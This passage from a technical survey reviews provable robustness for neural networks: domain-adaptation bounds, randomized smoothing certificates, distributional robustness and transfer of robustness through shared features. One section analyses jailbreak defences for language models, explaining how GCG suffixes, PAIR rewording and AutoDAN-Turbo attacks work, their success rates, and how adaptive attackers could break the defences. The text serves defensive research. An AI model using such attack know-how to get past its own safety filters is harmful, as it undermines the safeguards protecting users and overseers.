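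Huang and colleagues assume that the attacked images follow a stationary distribution. An attacker who computes each alteration against the current network violates this, since the distribution changes with every update, as Bashivan and colleagues had pointed out. The argument about teacher and student does not need the assumption. Allowing the attacker any point in the attack set gives

$$R^T_A(f)\;\le\;\mathbb E\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf 1[f(x')\neq t(x)]+R^T(t),$$

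where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the teacher is wrong on 12% of target images and an attacker can move the student away from the teacher's answer on 10%, the adversarial target error is at most 22%. The same reasoning explains why the simple pseudo-label baselines do well. Their labels come from a fixed teacher, and errors in those labels can add no more than the teacher's own error rate.

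The reported robustness is harder to accept. On Office-Home, the student based on CDAN scored 66.6% on clean images and 63.4% under AutoAttack with an attack limit of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is more than twelve times the one Wang and colleagues used. Yet accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 14 for their most robust variant on the same dataset. Undefended CDAN kept 18.5% accuracy under the larger attack, while undefended DANN kept 0.4% under the smaller one. In the transfer from art to product pictures, the student was even more accurate under AutoAttack (67.2%) than on clean images (66.2%). A worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

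The attacks were probably much weaker than their stated limit suggests, possibly because Huang and colleagues computed the test images against the frozen teacher as well, and such images would not necessarily fool the student. This would fit their definition of an attacked image as one that raises the loss of "the UDA classifier", meaning the domain adaptation model. They also used the same target images for training and testing, so the figures do not measure how well robustness carries over to new images from the target domain. On DomainNet, a larger collection with 345 classes, AutoAttack did far more damage. Accuracy in the transfer from infographics to real images fell from 49.3% to 8.6%, while an earlier method, SRoUDA, kept 22.1%.

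### Domains with no data at all

Unlabelled target images are not always available. For example, a car maker can't collect pictures of every road its cars will use. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (Zou and Liu, 2023) studies learners trained on labelled data from several domains, with no data from the target domain.

Their first theorem assumes that both the training domains and the target come from some distribution over domains, and it bounds the average adversarial risk over that distribution. The bound is the average adversarial risk on the training data, plus terms for the complexity of the class, plus sampling terms. For a loss between 0 and 1, one of these is

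$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2t}},$$

where $t$ is the number of training domains. With three domains and 95% confidence it is about 2.6, which is useless for an error rate. Lowering it to 0.1 takes roughly 2,000 domains, and extra images from the same three domains make no difference to it.

The other theorem takes a single fixed target. It measures the distance between two domains $P$ and $Q$ by the largest difference in adversarial risk that any classifier in the class has between them:

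$$D(P,Q)=\max_{f}\big|R^P_A(f)-R^Q_A(f)\big| .$$

The target's adversarial risk is then at most the sum of the average adversarial risk on the training data, a weighted average of the distances between the training domains, the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of training domains, and complexity and sampling terms. With three domains of 2,000 images each, the sampling terms are about 0.25, so the theorem works much better with few domains.

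This bound has no joint error term because $D$ compares actual errors, which depend on the labels. Computing the distance to the target therefore requires labelled target data. The distance also nearly restates the original question of how much worse a classifier can do on the target. A large network class probably contains a classifier that does well on the training domains and badly on the target, and that classifier alone makes the distance large.

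Zou and Liu give an example where the effect of distance can be calculated. Inputs in each of two classes follow a normal distribution around a mean, with the two means at opposite points $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Two further domains rotate the means by angles $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. A linear classifier learns from two of the three domains, and an $\ell_2$ attacker then moves inputs in the remaining one by up to $\varepsilon$. If the remaining domain is the middle one, the classifier points in exactly the right direction. If it is at either end, the classifier is off by $1.5\alpha$, and its adversarial error is

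$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon-\lVert\mu\rVert\cos(1.5\alpha)}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\lVert\mu\rVert=3$, $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\alpha=30^\circ$, the error is 2.3% in the middle and 13.1% at the ends. Without the attacker, these would be 0.1% and 1.7%.

Results on rotated MNIST digits were similar. Zou and Liu used six rotations from 0° to 75°, trained on five and tested on the sixth. Accuracy under PGD was about 95% for the four middle angles, but 90.8% at 0° and 89.0% at 75°.

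They also tested seven existing training methods for unseen domains, including ordinary training, on up to five datasets. None exceeded 11% accuracy under PGD on any dataset, and most were near zero. Plain adversarial training on all the training domains raised the average to 53.2%. Adding a penalty on the estimated distances between domains, as the second theorem suggests, gave 53.3%. Rotated digits, at over 93%, pull this average up. On OfficeHome the two methods scored 30.2% and 28.6%, and on a two-class coloured version of MNIST both scored about 51%, close to guessing.

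### When the attack set changes too

Every bound in this section assumes an attack set fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows any set, so a defender who expects a wider one, $A'$, can use it from the start, but the divergence will be larger and the joint error may be too. A defender who does not know $A'$ would have to add the variation bound of Dai and colleagues. The defender can measure variation over the known set $A$ with unlabelled target images, but bounding variation over $A'$ again requires an expansion function, which must now hold in the target domain. Huang and colleagues list unknown attacks as an open problem.

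The experiments measure accuracy under attack, and none of the results above gives a numerical value for a complete bound. For networks of this size, that value would be far above 1. Even with a VC dimension of only a million and 150,000 images from each domain, the sampling term in Wang and colleagues' theorem would be about 9, before any constant factor.

A defender who can label some target data can use a much simpler method, the random sample of 500 labelled target inputs described in the previous section. For a guarantee under attack, they would count only the images for which the model's answer is correct and provably the same throughout $A(x)$. The margin of error stays the same. This method doesn't require a divergence or a joint error, but it does require a proof for each image counted, which PGD and AutoAttack cannot provide.

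## Certificates and what they cover when the data or the attack changes

A certificate is a proof that a model's output on one input stays the same throughout an attack set. Randomized smoothing is the main way to obtain certificates for large image networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that later work builds on.

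### How randomized smoothing works

The method starts from any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. For an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to return after someone adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of $x$. To certify the answer:

1. Make many noisy copies of $x$ and run $f$ on each.
2. Take the most common answer as the prediction.
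3. From the counts, compute a lower confidence limit $p_1$ on the probability of that answer and an upper limit $p_2$ on the probability of any other.
4. If $p_1$ is larger than $p_2$, compute the certified radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image closer to $x$ than $R$ in straight-line distance. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$. An attacker with that budget could change a single entry by 163/255, or all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3/255.

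The proof is easiest with two classes. Suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. We know only that $f$ returns the first class on at least a share $p_1$ of the original cloud. Among all classifiers with this property, the one that does worst on the moved cloud is linear, with a boundary at right angles to $\delta$. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests. The linear classifier returns the first class on a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$ of the moved cloud, which is more than half whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. This limit equals $R$ when $p_2=1-p_1$. Since $f$ might be that linear classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

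Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the class and 100,000 more to estimate its probability, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They accepted a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns too large a radius. The number of copies also limits the radius. With $\sigma=0.5$, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 1.9, and a unanimous vote of 1,000 certifies about 1.2. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

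Everyday predictions need far fewer copies if the system may abstain when the vote is close. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can try to make the system abstain by looking for an image inside the certified radius on which the vote is nearly tied, because the certificate limits wrong answers there but doesn't prevent abstentions.

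### The scope of a certificate

The theorem holds regardless of how $f$ was trained, how the attacker searches or where $x$ comes from. A certificate therefore covers any attack that stays within the radius, including attacks not yet invented, and it is equally valid for a photograph, a sketch or an image from a camera introduced after training.

A certificate also works on images an attacker may already have altered. If $g$ is constant within $R$ of the image a system receives, and the original image lies within that distance, then $g$ would have given the original the same answer.

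However, that answer may be wrong. For a classifier that labels every image "cat", the certified radius grows without limit as the number of copies increases. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Measurements in unseen domains confirm that this share can fall, even though each certificate remains valid. There, $f$ may consistently misclassify the noisy copies, which leads to certified wrong answers, or it may split its votes between classes, which leads to small radii or none.

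With certificates, the test on 500 randomly chosen, labelled target images can cover every $\ell_2$ attack below a given size. If the smoothed classifier classifies 300 of them correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, its accuracy in that domain under any $\ell_2$ attack of size below 0.5 is at least about 54%, with 95% confidence. This ignores abstentions and the small chance of error in each certificate. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, certifying 500 images would take about 15 hours.

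There is no guarantee outside the radius of 0.64. Turning a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels white changes 75 colour values by 1 each, which moves the image an L2 distance of about 8.7. Bending an image slightly can also move it far outside the radius, because pixels along sharp edges change a lot.

### Other kinds of alteration

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the set of changes Gaussian smoothing can certify from the class probabilities is exactly an $\ell_2$ ball. This seriously limits certification against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because the corners of an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ are $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ from its centre, where $d$ is the number of entries in the input. An $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ therefore certifies an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$.

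For CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2.9/255. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 entries, so the same $\ell_2$ radius guarantees only 0.4/255. This is less than the smallest step between two stored pixel values. Certifying the usual 8/255 would take an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, which could in principle make up for the factor of $\sqrt d$. But the ImageNet results below stop at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, well short of the 12.2 required.

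Different noise suits different attack sets. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have used Laplace noise to certify $\ell_1$ balls and have extended smoothing to regions that are wider in some directions than in others. The survey also reports a series of negative results about smoothing.

For rotations, we can randomise the angle instead of the pixels. If rotating by $\theta_1$ and then by $\theta_2$ is the same as rotating by $\theta_1+\theta_2$, the theorem applies with the angle as the only input, so the size of the image doesn't matter. With a standard deviation of 10° and the probabilities from the earlier example, the certified radius is about 12.8°. Real images violate the condition slightly, since a rotation moves pixels off the grid and cuts off corners, so a full proof must also bound that error. The certificate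 covers only rotations, not attacks that also change the pixels.

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) use the same condition for colour balance, brightness and saturation, and prove that their versions of these changes satisfy it. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, so for hue shifts they choose noise whose distribution stays the same after any rotation of the wheel. Certified accuracy then does not depend on the size of the hue shift.

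### Certified accuracy of current image models

Since the theorem holds for any base classifier, $f$ can include a step that removes the noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then through a pre-trained classifier. The cleaned copies still differ somewhat from real photographs, so the team fine-tunes the classifier on copies with noise chosen by a gradient search to maximise the classifier's error.

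The main alternative is to limit how fast the network's output can change. If the vector of class scores is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and the top score is ahead of the next by a margin $m$, no $\ell_2$ change to the input smaller than $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can alter the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these methods, explains that this is of little use for ordinary networks because the true $L$ is unknown and the estimate that is easy to compute, the product of the constants of all the layers, is usually far too high. For example, twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give an estimate of about a million.

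*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the problem with a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The network uses orthogonal matrices (which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it), shifts of features between neighbouring positions, and absolute values. The product of the constants is then 1, and a single run of the network gives a certificate without sampling or the chance of error that sampling brings. Earlier networks of this kind were mostly small, but Hu and colleagues trained theirs with up to two billion parameters.

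The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing with denoiser | Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | – | – | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | – |
| 1 | 37% | 64% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 19% | 40% | – |
| 3 | 12% | 29% | – |

No single model achieves all the figures in a column, because the settings vary with the radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so the margin of error on their 74% is about nine percentage points. Their improvement over the best earlier denoising method at that radius, from 68% to 74%, is six images. Each certificate took 10,000 runs of a diffusion model with 552 million parameters. Smoothing has much higher certified accuracy at a radius of 1, but the Lipschitz network certifies an image in one run.

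On CIFAR-10, the two approaches are closer. The best Lipschitz network, trained with extra generated images, has 92.7% accuracy on clean images and certified accuracies of 81.7% at radius 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. The denoising method has 75.2% accuracy on clean images and certified accuracies of 69.6% at radius 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.

### Guarantees for a set of distributions

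The certificates above each cover one image. Other results bound a fixed model's average loss on every distribution within some distance of the source. They avoid the unknown joint error by restricting how the target may differ from the source, so the user has to supply the size of the shift.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, measure the shift by a Wasserstein distance. Imagine turning the source distribution into the target by moving each source example somewhere else, at a cost $c$ equal to the squared distance moved. Labels must stay the same. The Wasserstein distance $W(P,S)$ is the lowest average cost of turning $S$ into $P$. For a loss $\ell(z)$ on a labelled example $z$ and a budget $\rho$, they use the duality formula

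$$\max_{P:\,W(P,S)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P\,\ell(z)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{z_0\sim S}\max_z\big[\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The left side is a maximum over distributions, which nobody can search directly. The right side needs only one search per source example $z_0$, for the maximum over $z$ of $\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$, written $\phi_\gamma(z_0)$. Any $\gamma$ gives a valid upper limit. By the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, $\ell(z)\le\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$ for every pair of examples, and averaging over the way of moving $S$ to $P$ with the smallest average $c$ gives $\mathbb E_P\,\ell\le\mathbb E_S\,\phi_\gamma+\gamma\rho$. If the loss is linear with slope $a$, then $\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\ell(z_0)+a^2/(4\gamma)$, and the best choice of $\gamma$ limits the rise in average loss to $a\sqrt\rho$.

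For a neural network, the inner search can be NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore require a smooth loss and a large $\gamma$, so that the search has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small $\rho$, so the computable guarantee covers only small shifts. In their MNIST experiment, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images.

The full certificate also includes a sampling term that grows with the complexity of the model class. Sinha and colleagues leave this term out of their plots and concede that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use. The value of $\rho$ is an assumption about the attacker's budget when the shift comes from an attack, but someone would have to measure it for a natural shift. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), which applies a similar relaxation to smoothed classifiers,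 notes that the altered distribution cannot be described precisely in practice.

Kumar and colleagues drop the smoothness condition by adding noise to the input. Their model classifies just one noisy copy of each image. If the average distance between source images and their shifted versions is at most $\varepsilon$, and the noise is Gaussian, accuracy changes by at most

$$\psi(\varepsilon)=2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1 .$$

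The chance of a correct answer differs between an image and its shifted version by at most the total variation distance between their noise distributions, which is $\psi$ of the distance between the images. Because $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi$ over all pairs is at most $\psi$ of the average distance.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, accuracy can fall by at most about 20 percentage points, so a model with 80% accuracy on noisy source images keeps at least 60%. With $\varepsilon=2$ the limit is 95 points, which leaves no useful guarantee. The bound covers an attacker who uses the whole budget on vulnerable images and leaves robust ones unchanged. A certificate with the same radius for every image does not cover this attacker. Certifying a model's accuracy over the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples.

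For colour shifts, one version of the method gives the classifier a single randomly chosen colour channel and has a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10, whatever the size of the shift. But a photograph and a sketch of the same animal are not colour-shifted versions of each other, so their distance under this measure is infinite. Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather to future work. As with the other bounds, the guarantee holds for whatever $\varepsilon$ the user assumes, provided the labels do not change.

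Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, allow labels to change too. They use the Hellinger distance, which compares two probability densities point by point and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a classifier has error $e$ on the source, its error on any distribution within a Hellinger distance $\rho$ is at most

$$e+2C_\rho\sqrt{e(1-e)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e),\qquad C_\rho=\rho\,(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2},$$

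provided that $\rho^2\le1-\sqrt e$. The formula needs nothing about the network except its error, so there is no VC dimension and no Lipschitz constant. Weber and colleagues computed such bounds for large ImageNet and language classifiers. In a small synthetic comparison, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues became useless quickly as the shift grew, while theirs remained much tighter.

For a source error of 5%, the bound is 13% at $\rho=0.1$ and 37% at $\rho=0.3$. If only the proportion of "yes" labels changes, from 50% to 90%, the Hellinger distance is 0.32 and the bound allows an error of 40%. The true error could not exceed 9%, even if all the errors were on "yes" inputs. The bound is much higher because it has to cover every other shift of the same size.

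For some of those shifts, the error is as high as the bound allows. In one experiment, a digit's colour identified its class in training, and Weber and colleagues reversed the colours in a share $s$ of the test images. A classifier that relies entirely on colour makes no errors on the source and has an error rate of $s$ on the mixture, which is exactly the bound the formula gives.

If the source and target do not overlap, the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee. This happens with photographs that have a date printed in the corner, and with attacks that produce images that never occur in the source. The distance is easy to compute when only the label proportions change and the new proportions are known. Estimating it from unlabelled inputs is still "largely an open problem", according to Weber and colleagues.

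### Smoothing for language models

Text consists of separate symbols, so nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason why the image theorem does not carry over directly. SmoothLLM, the first jailbreak defence with a formal certificate, instead makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes a share $q$ of the characters in each at random, runs the model on every copy and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. If each copy independently fails to produce a jailbreak with probability $\alpha$, the attack fails with probability

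$$\sum_{t\ge N/2}\binom Nt\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the guarantee formally in terms of $\alpha$, the probability that the attack fails on a single copy of the prompt. With ten copies, the defence succeeds 95% of the time if $\alpha=0.7$ but only 37% of the time if $\alpha=0.4$, so voting lowers the defence's success rate when the attack still works on most copies.

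The calculation of $\alpha$ in the theorem assumes that the attacker's suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it stops working once $k$ or more of its characters change. Suppose the suffix makes up half of a 200-character prompt and the defence changes 20 characters. If $k=5$, more than 99% of copies have at least 5 changes in the suffix. If $k=13$, only about one copy in nine has the 13 changes needed, and the guaranteed success rate of the defence drops below 1%. Nobody can determine $k$ by looking at a prompt, and the attacker can search for a suffix with a higher $k$.

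*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a weaker, more realistic one, that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes. This still describes only the attacks that someone has measured.

In May 2026, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, added a repair step. The defence damages characters or words in each copy and then corrects the spelling, paraphrases, translates or summarises the result, so that the model receives normal text. Their theorem guarantees that the vote ends in a refusal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if each copy leads to a refusal with probability

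$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}.$$

With ten copies, the theorem's condition requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89 for a 95% guarantee. This is stricter than necessary, since the exact formula above shows that 0.7 is enough. With two copies, a faster setting that Lin and colleagues also tested, the condition would require a probability above 1, so the theorem cannot give a 95% guarantee.

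The larger weakness is that the theorem doesn't limit how low an attacker can make $\alpha$. It uses the refusal rate on a prompt to prove something about the vote on that same prompt, whereas the image theorem uses votes on one input to prove something about all its neighbours. Lin and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the amount of damage, and call the rate a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change, so it can't guarantee a rise.

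Erase-and-Check, an older defence, is closer to an image certificate. To cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it removes every number of tokens from 0 to 20 from the end of the prompt, runs a safety filter on each result and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these results is the harmful request without its suffix, so if the filter flags that request alone, the defence will also reject it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover rewritten requests or requests that the filter misses even without a suffix.

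Lin and colleagues compared these defences on harmful requests, and the table gives their results for Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. GCG adds an optimised nonsense suffix to the request, PAIR uses a second language model to reword it, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several strategies. The adaptive version of PAIR attacks the defended model directly. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model followed harmless instructions correctly.

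| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Adaptive PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 28% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

SemanticSmooth paraphrases or otherwise transforms the copies without damaging them first. The table shows the versions of SemanticSmooth and the new method in which a small trained network picks the operation for each prompt. The new method keeps nearly all of the model's usefulness, while Erase-and-Check stops more of the PAIR attacks but halves the share of instructions the model follows. Adaptive PAIR succeeded against the new method 16% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo. All four models in the study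 are now old.

The adaptive test is also limited. Lin and colleagues used only PAIR because their defence has no usable gradient, but Athalye and colleagues broke image defences of that kind by treating the step that blocked the gradient as if it did nothing. A stronger attacker might well do better than 22%, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Guarantees based on the design of the surrounding system don't depend on such votes.

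For models that take both images and text, the original image theorem can still apply to the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies such models against altered images, including images designed as jailbreaks, but not against changes to the text. Standard smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, which is impractical when the model must generate an answer for each copy, so the paper also studies how the certified radius shrinks with fewer copies.

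## How much robustness carries over through shared features

A defender who relies on adversarial training has to repeat it for every new task. This takes a lot of computation, and small datasets often contain too few images for it. It takes less computation to reuse the feature extractor of a network already trained to be robust, and train only a new last layer on ordinary images from the new task. If an attacker can barely change the features, they can barely change what the new layer computes from them, whatever the new classes are. Some of the robustness should then carry over, even without adversarial training on the new task.

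### A bound for a new last layer

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, made this precise for linear classifiers. Write the network as $f(x)=W\,h(x)$, where $h$ is the feature extractor and $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights per class. The sensitivity of $h$ on the images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the average distance by which an attacker can move their features:

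$$\kappa(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'\in A(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2 .$$

Suppose that the loss is cross-entropy and never exceeds $M$ on the domain, and let $w$ be the length of the longest row of $W$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_A(f)-R(f)\;\le\;2\,w\,\kappa(h)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If the features move by a distance $t$, each class score moves by at most $wt$, and cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. The last term accounts for generalising from the sample to the whole domain. The argument resembles the one Dai and colleagues use for their variation bound, with the clean image as the starting point.

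The bound requires a linear top layer, and the $n$ images must come from the target domain and not be used to train the network. As with the variation bound, a gradient search may underestimate $\kappa$, and a small rise in loss does not mean the classifier is good.

Unlike most quantities in such bounds, the sensitivity doesn't depend on labels, so a defender can measure it on unlabelled target images before deciding whether to use the network. Nern and colleagues measured it for two adversarially trained networks on three target tasks. The bound in the table is $2w\kappa$, without the sampling term. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and Intel Image of photographs of scenery.

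| Pretrained on | New task | Sensitivity | Bound on rise in loss | Measured rise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 0.74 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 19.4 | 0.80 | 84% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 6.5 | 0.47 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 60 | 4.14 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 213 | 9.4 | 87% | 0% |
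| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

The bound holds in every row, but it is between 12 and 55 times the measured rise. A uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of only 2.30, so none of these bounds rules out a useless classifier.

The sensitivity is more useful as a warning. The ImageNet network had a sensitivity of 1.27 on its own pretraining data. On Intel Image the sensitivity was about twice that, and nearly all the robustness carried over. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose small images must be enlarged about eightfold for this network, it was 12 and 42 times the ImageNet value, and most or all of the robustness disappeared. Sensitivities can only be compared within one feature extractor, because multiplying every feature by ten and dividing $W$ by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but makes the sensitivity ten times as large.

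A second theorem covers single images. If the network assigns $x$ to class $y$, no attack in $A(x)$ can change the answer as long as

$$\max_{x'\in A(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert_2\;<\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_j}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2},$$

where $W_j$ is the row of $W$ for class $j$. The right-hand side is the distance in feature space to the nearest decision boundary. On Intel Image, 56.2% of images met the condition with the ImageNet network, and all of them withstood the attack, but so did many that failed it. For CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 network, only 13.4% met it. With a proven limit on the left-hand side, this would be a certificate. Nern and colleagues estimated that side with an attack, so it is strong evidence rather than a proof.

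### Retraining the features

Most people who reuse a network retrain all of it, because this usually gives higher clean accuracy. The theorem still applies to the retrained network, but retraining changes $h$, so the sensitivity measured beforehand no longer gives a bound. When Nern and colleagues retrained every layer of the CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2% and robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%.

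With the ImageNet network, by contrast, retraining every layer gave higher robust accuracy than freezing the features: 38.4% compared with 15.8% on CIFAR-10, and 63.5% compared with 0% on Fashion-MNIST. Only in these two cases were the frozen features already unstable, so there was little robustness to lose, and retraining probably adapted the features to enlarged pictures. Freezing the features therefore helps only if they are already stable on the new images.

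Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, investigated which layers made a network robust. They took adversarially trained networks with 17 blocks of layers, reset the last few blocks and retrained those on clean images from the same dataset. Resetting only the final block or so did not reduce robustness under a 20-step PGD attack. As they reset more blocks, robustness dropped suddenly.

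They found that a smaller share of robustness carried over between datasets than in the best rows of Nern and colleagues' table. A CIFAR-10 classifier using frozen features from CIFAR-100 scored 72.1% on clean images and 17.7% under attack at 8/255. The same architecture adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself scored 87.3% and 45.8%. Nern and colleagues' 42.2% for the same pair of datasets comes from a newer source network, and the attacks may also differ.

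Shafahi and colleagues also froze an ImageNet network that kept about 27% accuracy under attacks of radius 5/255. The CIFAR-10 classifier built on it scored 22.7% under attack. They concluded that it maintained most of the 27%, but the two figures aren't comparable because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Of the pictures each network classified correctly without an attack, the ImageNet network still got about 46% right under attack, and the CIFAR-10 classifier got 26%. But a classifier built on an ordinary ImageNet network scored 0.01% under attack, so robust features clearly help. When there were few labelled images per class, freezing the robust features gave a better average of clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the new task.

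To get some of the clean accuracy back, Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers with a penalty for moving away from the robust features:

$$\min_{W,h}\;\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\ell(W h(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\lVert h(x_i)-h_0(x_i)\rVert_2\Big],$$

where $h_0$ is the original feature extractor. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
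| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Features frozen | 72.1% | 17.7% |

At $\lambda=0.005$ the network gains seven points of clean accuracy over the frozen version and keeps its robustness. The penalty compares features only on clean images, so it doesn't force the new extractor to be stable under attack, and no bound guarantees the network's robustness. The tests used PGD and one similar attack, and they predate AutoAttack. Such tests can overstate robustness. In one of Shafahi and colleagues' own checks, a classifier with five hidden layers on top of *ordinary* ImageNet features seemed to have 6.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD, but an attack with a different loss reduced it to zero.

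More recent measurements support this. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that networks more vulnerable on ImageNet were generally also more vulnerable on another task after a new linear layer was trained for it. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked 231 models across seven fine-tuning methods and reports that networks pick up non-robust features as they fit the new task, gaining accuracy and losing robustness. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three ordinary ImageNet networks and found that none was consistently the most robust across four datasets, but random noise often did about as much damage as their PGD attack, which suggests that the attack was weak.

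### Clean accuracy is a separate question

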